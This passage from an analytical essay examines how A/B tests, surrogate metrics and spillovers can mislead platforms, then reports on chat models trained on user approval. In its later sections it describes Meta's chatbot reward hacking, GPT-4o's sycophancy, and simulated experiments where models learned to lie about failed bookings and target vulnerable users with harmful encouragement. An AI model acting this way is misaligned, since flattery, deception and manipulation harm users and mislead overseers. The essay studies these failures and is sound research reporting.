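$$\text{predicted benefit} = 40 + 5 \times \text{approval}$$

A two-week test correctly finds that the new version raises average approval from 4 to 6. From this, the index predicts a gain of 10 points, but users actually lose 3. Approval and benefit were correlated in the old data because both depended on how well the chatbot could help, but flattery raises approval without helping anyone.

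Surrogacy fails here because users with the same approval benefit differently from the two versions. Those who give 4 thumbs-up have a benefit of 60 with the old version and 47 with the new one. The company can't make this comparison after two weeks because it doesn't yet know anyone's benefit. Even if it launched the new version and measured benefit six months later, it would again find 5 more points of benefit for each extra thumbs-up and might take that as confirmation. Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*.

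Athey and colleagues give clickbait as a similar example. If most past ads were informative, people who clicked were more likely to buy, but a clickbait ad can attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. They suggest adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website. A chatbot company could likewise ask users a week later whether the advice had worked, though this would help only if users could tell.

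Meta used the correlation between hearts and retention when choosing which feedback to train on, but users were not randomly assigned to leave hearts. In the Pandora experiment, estimates from similar non-randomized comparisons were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

Past experiments are a better source, because researchers can check whether the changes that raised approval also raised the long-term outcome. But a company needs at least as many long experiments as there are surrogates in its index, and few companies have enough. Chance can also create a false link. If one group happens to include more enthusiastic users, it will have both more approval and better retention, even when the treatment does nothing. Over many small experiments, approval and retention would seem to be correlated. Researchers can avoid this by randomly splitting the users in each experiment into two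 halves and measuring approval in one and retention in the other.

A good surrogate can also stop predicting long-term outcomes once a team starts optimizing for it. One workshop participant gave the example of a platform where people active on day 7 tended to be active on day 60. A team could raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, but it would have no reason to expect day-60 activity to rise too.

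### The case for short tests

Most workshop participants did not think sign reversals were a common problem. They suspected that published examples exaggerate how often they happen, because surprising results are more interesting to write about. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) found that decisions about Netflix experiments based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months in 95% of cases. Researchers at Microsoft reported in 2012 that they could not find any experiment in which a significant result had become significant in the opposite direction.

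Short tests also let companies run more experiments. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 a year, which would be impossible if each had to last two years. The Netflix researchers argue that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, running more experiments is worth more than the added reliability of measuring long-term effects directly. A team can also repeat a short test if a result looks odd, or try again with a different version.

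Some harms appear quickly. Piccardi and colleagues detected a change in people's feelings towards the other party after altering their feeds for only a week. If a new chatbot started telling people to stop taking their medication, a company would want to catch it in a small test that it could end the same day. But a short test can catch a harm only if someone measures it. The flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update was there from the first reply, and a longer test that looked only at thumbs-up ratings might have missed it too.

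The evidence that short tests are reliable is weakest for the changes that worry critics most. Two months is too short to reveal a harm that takes two years to appear. Microsoft's standard also would not count a significant gain that later became a small, insignificant loss as a reversal. Sigerson and colleagues list changes to content quality among the few cases where reversals are more common, and a system trained on approval signals may well change quality. They also note that teams usually end an experiment early if the results are clearly bad, so companies know much less about how harmful changes develop over time than about successful ones.

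## Effects that reach people outside the treatment group

Even a long experiment can miss effects on people outside the treatment group. If people with a new feed start posting differently, their friends in the untreated group see those posts. This is a *spillover*, an effect of one person's treatment on other people. Spillovers can make the result of an A/B test too small, too large or wrong in sign, and adding more users does not correct the error.

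### The arithmetic of a launch

Write $Y(z, p)$ for a person's average outcome, where $z$ is 1 if that person has the new system and 0 if not, and $p$ is the share of all people who have it. A small A/B test estimates the direct effect, with $p$ close to zero:

$$Y(1, p) - Y(0, p)$$

A company that launches the system to everyone causes the society-wide effect:

$$Y(1, 1) - Y(0, 0)$$

In the simplest case, a person's outcome is $Y = az + bp$, where $z$ is 1 if the person has the system and 0 if not, and $p$ is the share of other people who have it. The direct effect of having the system, with $p$ held fixed, is $(a + bp) - bp = a$. The society-wide effect, from nobody having it to everybody having it, is $a + b$. If $Y$ is hostility towards the other party, in standard deviations, and $a$ is 0.03, the society-wide effect is $0.03 + b$.

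| Effect of everyone else having it ($b$) | Result of the A/B test | Society-wide effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 |

The company would measure 0.03 in every row. With $b = -0.10$, it would conclude that the system makes people more hostile, although launching it would make them less hostile. Treating half of all users would not reveal the problem. With $b = 0.10$, both groups would then be 0.05 SD more hostile than before, and the difference between them would still be 0.03.

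Spillovers may not grow in proportion to the share of users treated. A politician might ignore a new ranking while 5% of followers have it, then rewrite every post once most of them do. In that case, even a perfect measurement of spillovers at 5% would poorly predict the spillovers from a full launch.

### Friends and followers

Some of the clearest evidence of spillovers comes from a Facebook experiment on approval signals. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-week test of a new way to reply to Stories, which are short-lived photos and videos. The old design showed all the emojis in a scrolling bar, and the new one hid them behind a single thumbs-up or heart. Viewers with the new design sent about 24% fewer emoji replies and 11% more text replies.

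Facebook also measured the effect on people who posted Stories. When it assigned individual users at random, it found no detectable change in the emoji replies these creators received (a rise of 0.7%, give or take 2.4 points). Creators in both groups got replies from viewers in both groups, so they lost about the same number. When Facebook instead assigned whole clusters of users who often interacted, creators in the treated clusters received 6.4% fewer emoji replies than those in the control clusters.

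Even the clustered estimate of 6.4% is far too low. Each emoji reply has a sender and a recipient, so if everyone had the new design, replies received would fall by roughly as much as replies sent, or about 24%. The clustered experiment captured only about a quarter of that effect, mainly because most interactions still crossed between clusters.

Hostile content can also spread through contacts. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from some users for six weeks, those users' own posts became less toxic. This does not show how the change in their posts affected the people who read them. The treated users also moved some of their activity to platforms where nothing was hidden, which they could not have done if every platform had hidden toxic posts.

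### Politicians and publishers who adapt

In January 2018, Facebook announced that it would rank its feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) uses leaked internal documents to describe the change and its consequences. Facebook's internal point system gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30. An argument with ten significant comments therefore counted as much as 300 likes, before adjustments for who was interacting with whom.

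Facebook's researchers visited political parties in Europe and reported their findings in April 2019. The social media team of one Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from half positive and half negative to 80% negative, "explicitly as a function of the change to the algorithm". Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India. Some European parties said they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform. The head of the publisher BuzzFeed told Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

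An A/B test of the new ranking could hardly have detected that parties would respond to it with angrier posts. If 1% of viewers had the new ranking, a party's total comments and shares would barely have changed, so its staff would have had no reason to write differently. If they had done so anyway, users in both groups would have seen the angrier posts.

Politicians have an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks, so the parties' statements don't prove that the ranking changed their behaviour. The Washington Post (2021) asked Dominik Batorski, a founder of a Polish social media analytics firm, to compare those statements with the parties' public posts. Negative posts seemed more likely to get many shares after 2018. But Civic Platform, one of the two largest parties, had turned more negative in 2015, when it lost power, and the main page of its rival Law and Justice became more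 positive after 2018. The party in Facebook's report may have been neither of these, and much of the fighting happened away from official pages. So there is reasonable evidence that the reward for negativity grew in Poland, but much weaker evidence that parties in general responded to it.

Researchers found that by the first half of 2019, shares of local Republican parties' Facebook posts had doubled relative to shares of local Democratic parties' posts. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* quotes them as saying only that the 2018 ranking change could possibly have caused this.

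More systematic evidence on how people respond to likes comes from Twitter. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues followed 7,331 users through 12.7 million tweets. When the likes and shares a user got for expressing outrage doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. The team adjusted for how often people tweeted and how many followers they had, but this part of the study was observational, so something else may have driven both the feedback and the outrage. The effect was smaller among people who had been tweeting for longer. But a politician with a large following may see feedback change by far more than a factor of two.

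Adaptation can also make a ranking look better in a test than it is. In *More on experimental equilibrium effects*, a former employee of a social media company, writing as squidgetx, recalls an internal report on users whose ranking the company had switched off for a few weeks. These users spent less time on the platform and scrolled past more posts, and the report concluded that ranking was good for users. But their unranked feed was made up of posts that people had written for a ranked one. People had spent years posting large amounts of mediocre material because the algorithm would bury whatever nobody liked. If the platform had never ranked posts, they might have posted less of it.

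Eckles (2021), in *Algorithmic transparency and assessing effects of algorithmic ranking*, raised the same problem with the US Senate about an experiment at Twitter. In the experiment, politicians reached more people through the ranked feed than through a chronological one. But politicians had tuned their tweets to the ranked feed and would change them if everyone's feed became chronological. Eckles, who had worked at Facebook and was a consultant to Twitter, would not have been surprised if key results disappeared or reversed after that change.

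### When everyone else is on the platform

People also adjust to what is normal around them. Brady's team found that Twitter users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict. If a ranking makes outrage more common, users may copy it even if they have never received a like for an outraged post.

A platform can also affect people who never open it. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, tested this with more than 1,000 US college students. They asked students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They then asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, for all participating students at their university to deactivate together. The team would later draw a price at random and make real offers to students whose answers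 implied they would accept.

| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to leave if others were also asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

The notation from the launch example helps to explain how the same students could want both. Let $V(z, p)$ be the value of four weeks to a student, where $z$ now stands for using TikTok and $p$ for the share of other students who use it. Then

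$$V(1,1) - V(0,1) = 55 \qquad \text{and} \qquad V(1,1) - V(0,0) = -24$$

Subtracting the first from the second gives $V(0,1) - V(0,0) = -79$. Being off TikTok while everyone else is on it is apparently $79 worse than being off it when nobody is on it. For Instagram, the difference is $53. These figures are rough because the offer covered only participating students, and everyone else would have kept posting. Students who didn't use the platforms wanted them gone even more, and 83% of TikTok's nonusers would have paid something to have it removed.

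Among students who wanted a platform gone but kept using it, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason. As a check, the survey also included Maps, an app with no social side, and only 5% would have preferred a world without it.

The share of students who feel trapped depends on how it is measured. In the paid experiment, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having the platform on campus, but only 33% said in a survey that they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Bursztyn and colleagues report that the two measures are highly correlated among individuals, so the students were probably not answering at random, but I would not rely on any single percentage.

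The result complicates deactivation experiments like the one in 2020, because most participants' friends stayed on Facebook. Participants may have felt better for not using Facebook and worse for being left out, and the experiment measured the combined effect. If everyone had left, only the benefit would remain. This is a guess, because the study measured what people would pay, not their wellbeing. The study also concerns whether a platform exists rather than how its feed works, and students might fear missing out just as much if the feed were chronological.

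### Algorithms that learn from both groups

During an experiment comparing two versions of a ranking model, a platform keeps training both on new user reactions. If the versions share one pool of data, each learns partly from the other's users. Brennan, Lin and colleagues call the resulting error "symbiosis bias" in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023).

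Suppose a new version promotes posts from angry strangers, and its users react to some of them. Those reactions enter the shared data, so the old version starts promoting the same strangers. Users of both versions then see more angry posts, and the company finds little difference between the two groups.

Brennan's team, mostly from Google, found signs of this in a large recommendation system. The company had used a version that promoted recently published content for a quarter of its traffic, divided by country. Among the control countries, engagement with recent content rose more where people's tastes were similar to those in treated countries. The treated countries showed no such pattern, so the old version seems to have learned from the new one but not the reverse. The comparison of control countries is correlational, and the team does not consider it fully rigorous.

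Even a slight change can alter what a system learns. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign on a video platform that changed at most one in 400 of the recommendations treated users got. The paper reports that their total use of the platform rose by about 2% that week, and attributes the size of the effect partly to the recommender adapting in response.

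A company can train each version on data from only that version's users. But with less data both versions perform worse, and the decline may be larger for the one with fewer users. Using two groups of equal size and leaving everyone else out of the analysis makes the comparison fairer. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the shared data and giving less weight to examples that a version would probably not have collected itself. To do this, the company has to estimate how likely each version was to make each recommendation, which Brennan's team thinks may be difficult.

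### Experiments that can detect spillovers

#### Randomizing whole groups

In a *cluster-randomized* experiment, researchers assign whole groups, such as towns, schools or sets of friends, to treatment or control. People in a treated town live with $p$ near 1 and people in a control town with $p$ near 0, so comparing them comes close to measuring the society-wide effect. If spillovers stay entirely within groups, the comparison can give an unbiased estimate of that effect, according to *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026).

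Facebook used this method to test a change that moved job listings with few applications higher up the page. Applications to jobs that nobody had yet applied for rose by 71.8% when it randomized individuals, but by only 49.7% when it randomized commuting zones. The individual test overstated the effect because treated users applied to these jobs first, so later applications from the control group no longer counted.

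Randomizing groups instead of individuals makes estimates less precise. In Facebook's experiment, the 95% interval extended 5.1 points either side of the estimate when individuals were randomized and 17.8 points when commuting zones were. If the two halves of the experiment were about the same size, Facebook would have needed about twelve times as many people in the commuting-zone half to match the precision of the individual half.

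People in the same group tend to resemble each other, so surveying another person in a town adds less information than surveying someone somewhere new. If each group has $m$ people and a share $\rho$ of the variation in the outcome lies between groups, the number of people needed is multiplied by

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

A simple comparison needs about 17,400 people on each side to detect an effect of 0.03 SD. With groups of 100 and $\rho = 0.02$, it needs about 3 times as many, or 52,000 people in 520 groups on each side. With towns of 10,000, it needs about 201 times as many, or 3.5 million people in 350 towns on each side. Bigger groups contain more of the spillovers, but making them 100 times larger reduces the number of groups needed by only about a third.

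Karrer and colleagues describe the same trade-off for clusters of Facebook users. Putting everyone in one cluster would contain every spillover but leave nobody to compare them with. They usually randomize individuals within some clusters and assign other clusters as a whole, then compare the results. If outcomes for treated people differ between the two sets of clusters by more than chance would explain, there are spillovers.

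#### Varying the share treated

Researchers can also give the new system to half the people in some towns and to nobody in others. In the example with $a = 0.03$ and $b = 0.10$, untreated people in the half-treated towns would be 0.05 SD more hostile than people in the untreated towns, entirely because of spillover. Within the half-treated towns, treated people would be 0.03 SD more hostile than their untreated neighbours, which is the direct effect. Doubling the spillover to represent a full launch and adding the direct effect gives a total effect of 0.13 SD.

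Doubling the spillover measured when half of a town is treated also doubles its error, so estimating the effect of a full launch with the same precision takes about four times as many towns. The estimate is also right only if spillovers grow in proportion to the share of people treated. Treating everyone in a third set of towns would test this, but would leave fewer towns in each set.

#### Launching in some regions first

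A company that intends to launch a product everywhere can choose at random which regions get it first. The regions that wait serve as a control group until they get it too. Suppose 20 regions go first and 20 wait. If average attitudes vary across regions with a standard deviation (SD) of 0.1, the minimum detectable effect is about 0.09 SD, however many people the company surveys in each region. If the company also surveys people before the launch, it can compare changes in attitude instead. If those changes vary across regions by only 0.03 SD, the minimum drops to about 0.027 SD.

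Once the launch reaches every country, the company has no control group, so it can only measure effects that appear before then. It also has to choose the order of countries at random. Starting with those where it fears violence may reduce harm, but comparing them with the rest will give misleading results. In 2020, Facebook was already changing its ranking in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar, but Mark Zuckerberg did not want to extend the changes if that reduced engagement.

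Regions also have to be large enough to contain the behaviour being studied. A Polish party writes for the whole of Poland, so randomizing Polish towns would not show whether the feed had made it more negative. Randomizing countries might, but there are only about 200, and they differ in many ways besides their feeds.

### Could the spillovers be small or harmless?

Spillovers may be too small to matter in most experiments. Karrer and colleagues note that earlier published experiments generally found weak evidence of them, perhaps because the estimates were imprecise. They picked their own two examples from many because the spillovers were large. Effects also shrank quickly from step to step in the Stories experiment. In the treated clusters, emoji replies sent fell by 24%, the number of creators who got any feedback by 1.2%, and the number who posted on a given day by 0.25%.

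Some spillovers are beneficial. In the jobs experiment, employers in the treated commuting zones were about 17% more likely to post another job, though the interval runs from 1% to 33%. Facebook could not have measured this effect by randomizing job seekers, because the same employers would have heard from both treated and untreated job seekers.

The reward for negativity may also be weaker than the Polish and Spanish parties believed. *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement* (Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak, 2025) covers six million Facebook posts by 97 news organizations in six countries, including Poland and Spain. Negative posts were rarer than others and got less engagement. But most of these posts date from after October 2020, when Facebook had already cut the weight of an angry reaction from five points to zero. The study also looked at news organizations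 rather than parties, and negative news, such as a report of a flood, differs from an attack on an opponent. On Twitter, Brady's team found that likes and shares predicted later outrage more reliably than they predicted negative language in general.

The best experiments on spillovers counted replies, job applications and views of recent content. None of them measured political attitudes, wellbeing or how people treat each other, so the larger effect that Stray and colleagues expect from a platform-wide launch is still a conjecture. Eckles told the Senate in 2021 that clear evidence on the broader benefits or harms of ranking was lacking, and it is still lacking for spillover effects on attitudes.

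Between Facebook's opening and 2020, affective polarization rose by an estimated 0.34 SD. Unless something else was pushing polarization down, Facebook's society-wide effect over that period cannot have been much larger than this. It was probably considerably smaller, because polarization was already rising decades before Facebook existed. The trend is therefore consistent with spillovers anywhere from zero to ten times the estimated 0.031 SD effect of one person leaving Facebook.

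## What happens when chat models are trained on user approval

Training a chat model on user approval changes what it writes in ways engineers cannot easily predict. When Meta trained its chatbot on heart reactions, the replies became more cheerful and included more goodbyes. ChatGPT became much more flattering after a GPT-4o update that OpenAI later withdrew, which had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training along with other changes. Users in both companies' A/B tests approved of the new versions.

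### Why Meta chose hearts

Han and colleagues considered several signals that Meta could train its chatbot on, including hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down and whether a user came back the next day. They wanted one that was common enough to learn from, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. Hearts were more closely linked to second-week activity than thumbs-up or thumbs-down were. A thumbs-up rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 5% higher odds of being active in the second week, and the same increase in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

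People tend to leave hearts on encouraging messages, often at the end of a conversation, so the reward model learned mostly about tone. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time, but it was poor at telling accurate from inaccurate replies. It also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely leave a heart when a chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data barely helped, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to correct for this.

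Han's team then tested whether the reward model could predict live results by using it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in the rate of heart reactions that Meta had seen in A/B tests. The team suggests using the score to block any new version that would lower this rate, alongside checks for helpfulness, accuracy and safety. The test did not examine whether hearts reflect anything that matters to users a month later.

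### What the live test found

Each of the three chatbot versions answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The table's heart-reaction rates come from this test, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% (0.7 to 18.7) | +28% (18.7 to 37.4) |
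| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Mistaken refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The intervals are probably too narrow. Han and colleagues calculated them as if every prompt were a separate random draw, but Meta randomized users, and a user who leaves one heart is likely to leave others. The formula for towns and other groups, $1 + (m-1)\rho$, applies here too, with each user as a group of prompts. If every user sent ten prompts and $\rho$ was 0.03, the variance would be 27% larger, and the 9.7% gain would no longer be significant. The 28% gain is much more secure, because it would stay significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

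The paper's percentages for the falls in helpfulness, 4% and 16%, mean little because the score has no natural zero. Meta trained the helpfulness model to predict which of two replies an annotator would prefer, so only the differences between scores are meaningful. If the scores kept their training scale, the 0.25 difference at the larger weight implies that annotators would prefer the version with no weight on hearts about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% at the smaller weight. These losses are noticeable, but a user might not spot them in a single conversation.

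#### Where the extra hearts came from

Both heart-trained versions wrote replies about as long as before, but more cheerful and with more exclamation marks, and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it kept wishing them a fantastic day and saying "Bye!" Engineers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the score in a way its designers did not intend.

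The goodbyes are the most obvious fault, but they account for little of the 28% gain in hearts. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, so raising their share of replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain must have come from something else, such as the warmer tone, which is less clearly a fault.

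Part of the gain may also come from Meta's choice to divide hearts by prompts, because shorter conversations can raise that rate even if nobody leaves more hearts. Suppose one conversation in 100 gets one heart and the average conversation has ten prompts, so the rate is one heart per 1,000 prompts. If the average falls to eight prompts, the rate rises by 25% with the same number of hearts per conversation. The paper does not report conversation length or hearts per user, so readers cannot tell how much this mattered.

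Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. In these conversations, a warm answer can easily differ from a good one, and relationship advice also affects someone outside the chat.

Han and colleagues report only one outcome from the live test, the rate of heart reactions. They chose hearts partly because hearts are linked with retention, but they do not say whether people given the heart-trained versions kept using Meta AI for longer, and they leave retention and trust to future work. They also do not report whether users were better informed, felt better or treated other people differently. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that training on hearts changes a model's behaviour and increases hearts, but no evidence about whether it helped or harmed users.

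### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update had a much larger effect on public opinion, though its causes are less clear. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, reconstructs the update's history from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers made many candidates for a new version of GPT-4o, which was then ChatGPT's default model. They A/B tested the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety with some users. Users preferred the responses of a candidate known inside the company as HH to the others' and were more likely to come back to it daily.

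The update combined a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*, a chat model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put more of the blame on the ratings, reporting that OpenAI's teams examined HH and found its training gave too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

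Neither account mentions a version of HH trained without the new reward, which would have separated the reward's effect from those of the other changes. Meta's experiment isolates the effect of its reward better, because its three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. OpenAI's testers found HH too eager to keep conversations going, whereas Meta's chatbot became too quick to end them. "Approval" covers reactions that people leave at different moments and for different reasons, so training on one may not have the same result as training on another.

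Before the release, a team called Model Behavior, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said that it felt off. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI's milder account is that some expert testers felt the behaviour was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style, and that no one explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Both accounts agree that OpenAI had good results on its standard evaluations and with users, and that it acted on the users' response despite some doubts from its own experts.

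OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and people complained immediately. One user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The company also found more serious problems, such as replies that fuelled anger or urged people to act on impulse. On Sunday night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

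The version OpenAI went back to was also sycophantic, though less so than the one it withdrew. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and those updates included GG, the March version that the company had just restored. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

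### Why the test could not find the fault

A new version of a chat model can gain approval while helping people less, as in the earlier example of the flattering chatbot. An A/B test would measure the gain in approval correctly, and a larger test would measure it more precisely, making the company more confident in releasing the worse model.

OpenAI had also used approval ratings to train the model, so testing whether users liked it measured what the training had aimed for. A good result showed that the training had worked, but could not show whether user approval was the right goal.

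Choosing the candidate with the highest approval from several adds to the problem, because it selects for flattery as well as helpfulness. If the two qualities vary equally among five candidates, are unrelated to each other and raise approval by the same amount, the winner will on average be about 0.8 standard deviations above a typical candidate in both.

A test scored on return visits might not have helped. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post after the rollback, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That could help if people tire of flattery after a few weeks. But HH had already scored well on daily return visits, so people may come back because of the flattery. A company would need a longer test to find out which effect is stronger, and that test would still measure only whether people use the product.

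Two things may explain why the public noticed in two days what the A/B test had missed. First, an average can rise when many people like a model slightly more and a few dislike it intensely, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that it was OpenAI's most vocal users who hated HH. Second, users could compare its replies once everyone had the model, whereas people in a small test mostly see only their own. Someone whose business plan gets lavish praise may believe it, but will find that harder after seeing ChatGPT praise a stranger's plan for a soggy cereal cafe.

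Engineers can test for sycophancy directly, without users, by stating the same false claims to the old and new versions and counting how often each agrees. OpenAI had no such test in its release process, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests, try some models on volunteers before release and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B results look good. These tests should catch another version as sycophantic as HH, but they will not catch a fault that nobody has thought to look for.

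### Preferences before and after the rollback

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on user preferences long before April 2025. The article, reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), calls the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two responses to the same question and asked which they preferred. OpenAI used their choices to train the model.

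Comparisons like these avoid some of the problems with hearts. Both responses answer the same question, so differences between users or topics affect training less. A user can also prefer one response without liking it enough to leave a heart. But people still choose within moments of reading, before acting on the answer or checking it.

Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user approval improved little on OpenAI's internal tests of science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers and pick a favourite. OpenAI tracked a similar measure internally, called the "win rate". LM Arena, the win rate and A/B tests all depend on what people like at first sight, so they are not independent evidence that a model is good. If flattery improves results on one, it will probably improve results on the others.

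One person who worked on the model told the Journal that the increase in daily use was "like a 'wow' bump". The article gives no figure and does not say whether the increase was measured in a randomized comparison. It also reports that some employees had warned that relying too much on user preferences could make the model unsafe.

There are good reasons to use such signals anyway. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share the priorities of ordinary users. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down often means something went wrong. Some users also valued the agreeableness that others called a fault. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less agreeable GPT-5 in August 2025, many complained that it was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user told him that the strong bonds people had formed with the old model were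 a measure of its success. Approval data cannot show whether that user was better off, because the user would approve of GPT-4o either way.

In December 2025, with Google gaining ground, Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". OpenAI told the Journal that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence and had balanced that feedback with expert review and testing. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also took people's preference for GPT-4o's warmth into account when developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and let users adjust the chatbot's warmth. By October 2026, OpenAI was putting more emphasis on ChatGPT contradicting people when justified, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*. None of these accounts states how much weight user approval now has in training, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is closer to Meta's 0.1 or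 Meta's 0.3.

### Training on simulated users who reward harm

Meta and OpenAI combined approval with other rewards. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what a model might learn from approval when it has fewer constraints. The experiment used language models to simulate the users. Running it on real people would have been expensive and, for some topics, probably unethical.

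The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. The model chatted with simulated users, and a second model predicted how each user would rate the conversation. The team then trained the chat model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst, and repeated the process with the updated model. In each of the four settings, the simulated users tended to approve of something harmful or dishonest.

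| Setting | What users tended to approve of | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations like therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip | Hearing nothing about a failed booking | Claim success, or talk them out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Conversations after the choice had gone well for them | Leave out the risks |
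| Political questions | Agreement | Agree even with extreme views |

The model learned these behaviours within a few rounds of training, despite earlier safety training against them. Several of Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest more than three times the size of Llama-3-8B, also became more harmful.

#### When only a few users are vulnerable

In the therapy setting, the team also tried a more realistic mix, in which as few as 2% of simulated users rewarded harmful replies. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else sensible advice.

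Suppose 98 out of 100 users approve only of responsible replies and two approve only of harmful ones. A model that always replies responsibly gets 98 approvals, and one that always replies harmfully gets two. A model that can tell the users apart and adapts its replies gets all 100. Approval is therefore highest when the model gives harmful replies only to the users who approve of them.

Each conversation began with a description of the user that helped the model identify vulnerable users, who were described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. But the result held when the team removed the statement that these users were gullible. A real chatbot that remembers past conversations may have similar clues.

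Targeted harm is very hard to detect from average effects. If a model harms 2% of users by 0.5 SD each and doesn't affect the rest, the average effect is 0.01 SD, and a simple comparison would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it. A comparison of only the vulnerable users would need about 63 per group. But the company would have to know which users were vulnerable, and its approval data would show them as especially satisfied.

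Standard tests did little to reveal the harmful behaviour either. Williams and colleagues ran their most harmful models through public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and the scores were often barely different from the original model's. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, they were no different. OpenAI's evaluations of HH looked good because none of them tested for sycophancy. Companies that rely on general benchmarks may miss harmful behaviour because the questions never include the cues that trigger it.

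The team's remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three-quarters of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of travelling instead, which a user would be less likely to notice.

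#### How much the simulation proves

Williams and colleagues decided in advance which replies the simulated users would like, so the experiment does not show how many real people would approve of replies that encourage them to take drugs. They acknowledge that the advice setting was unrealistic. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and approval was the only reward in the main runs.

The simulation does show that a model trained with ordinary methods can learn to identify and exploit such users if they exist, without anybody intending it. The team argues that this matters if even a small fraction of real users give such feedback. Meta saw a milder effect of the same kind. Users rewarded goodbyes, and during training the model started saying goodbye to people who were not leaving.

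### How real users rate worrying conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar behaviour in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. They call these outcomes *disempowerment*. They could usually judge only the potential for disempowerment from a transcript, because they did not know what the person valued or what happened next.

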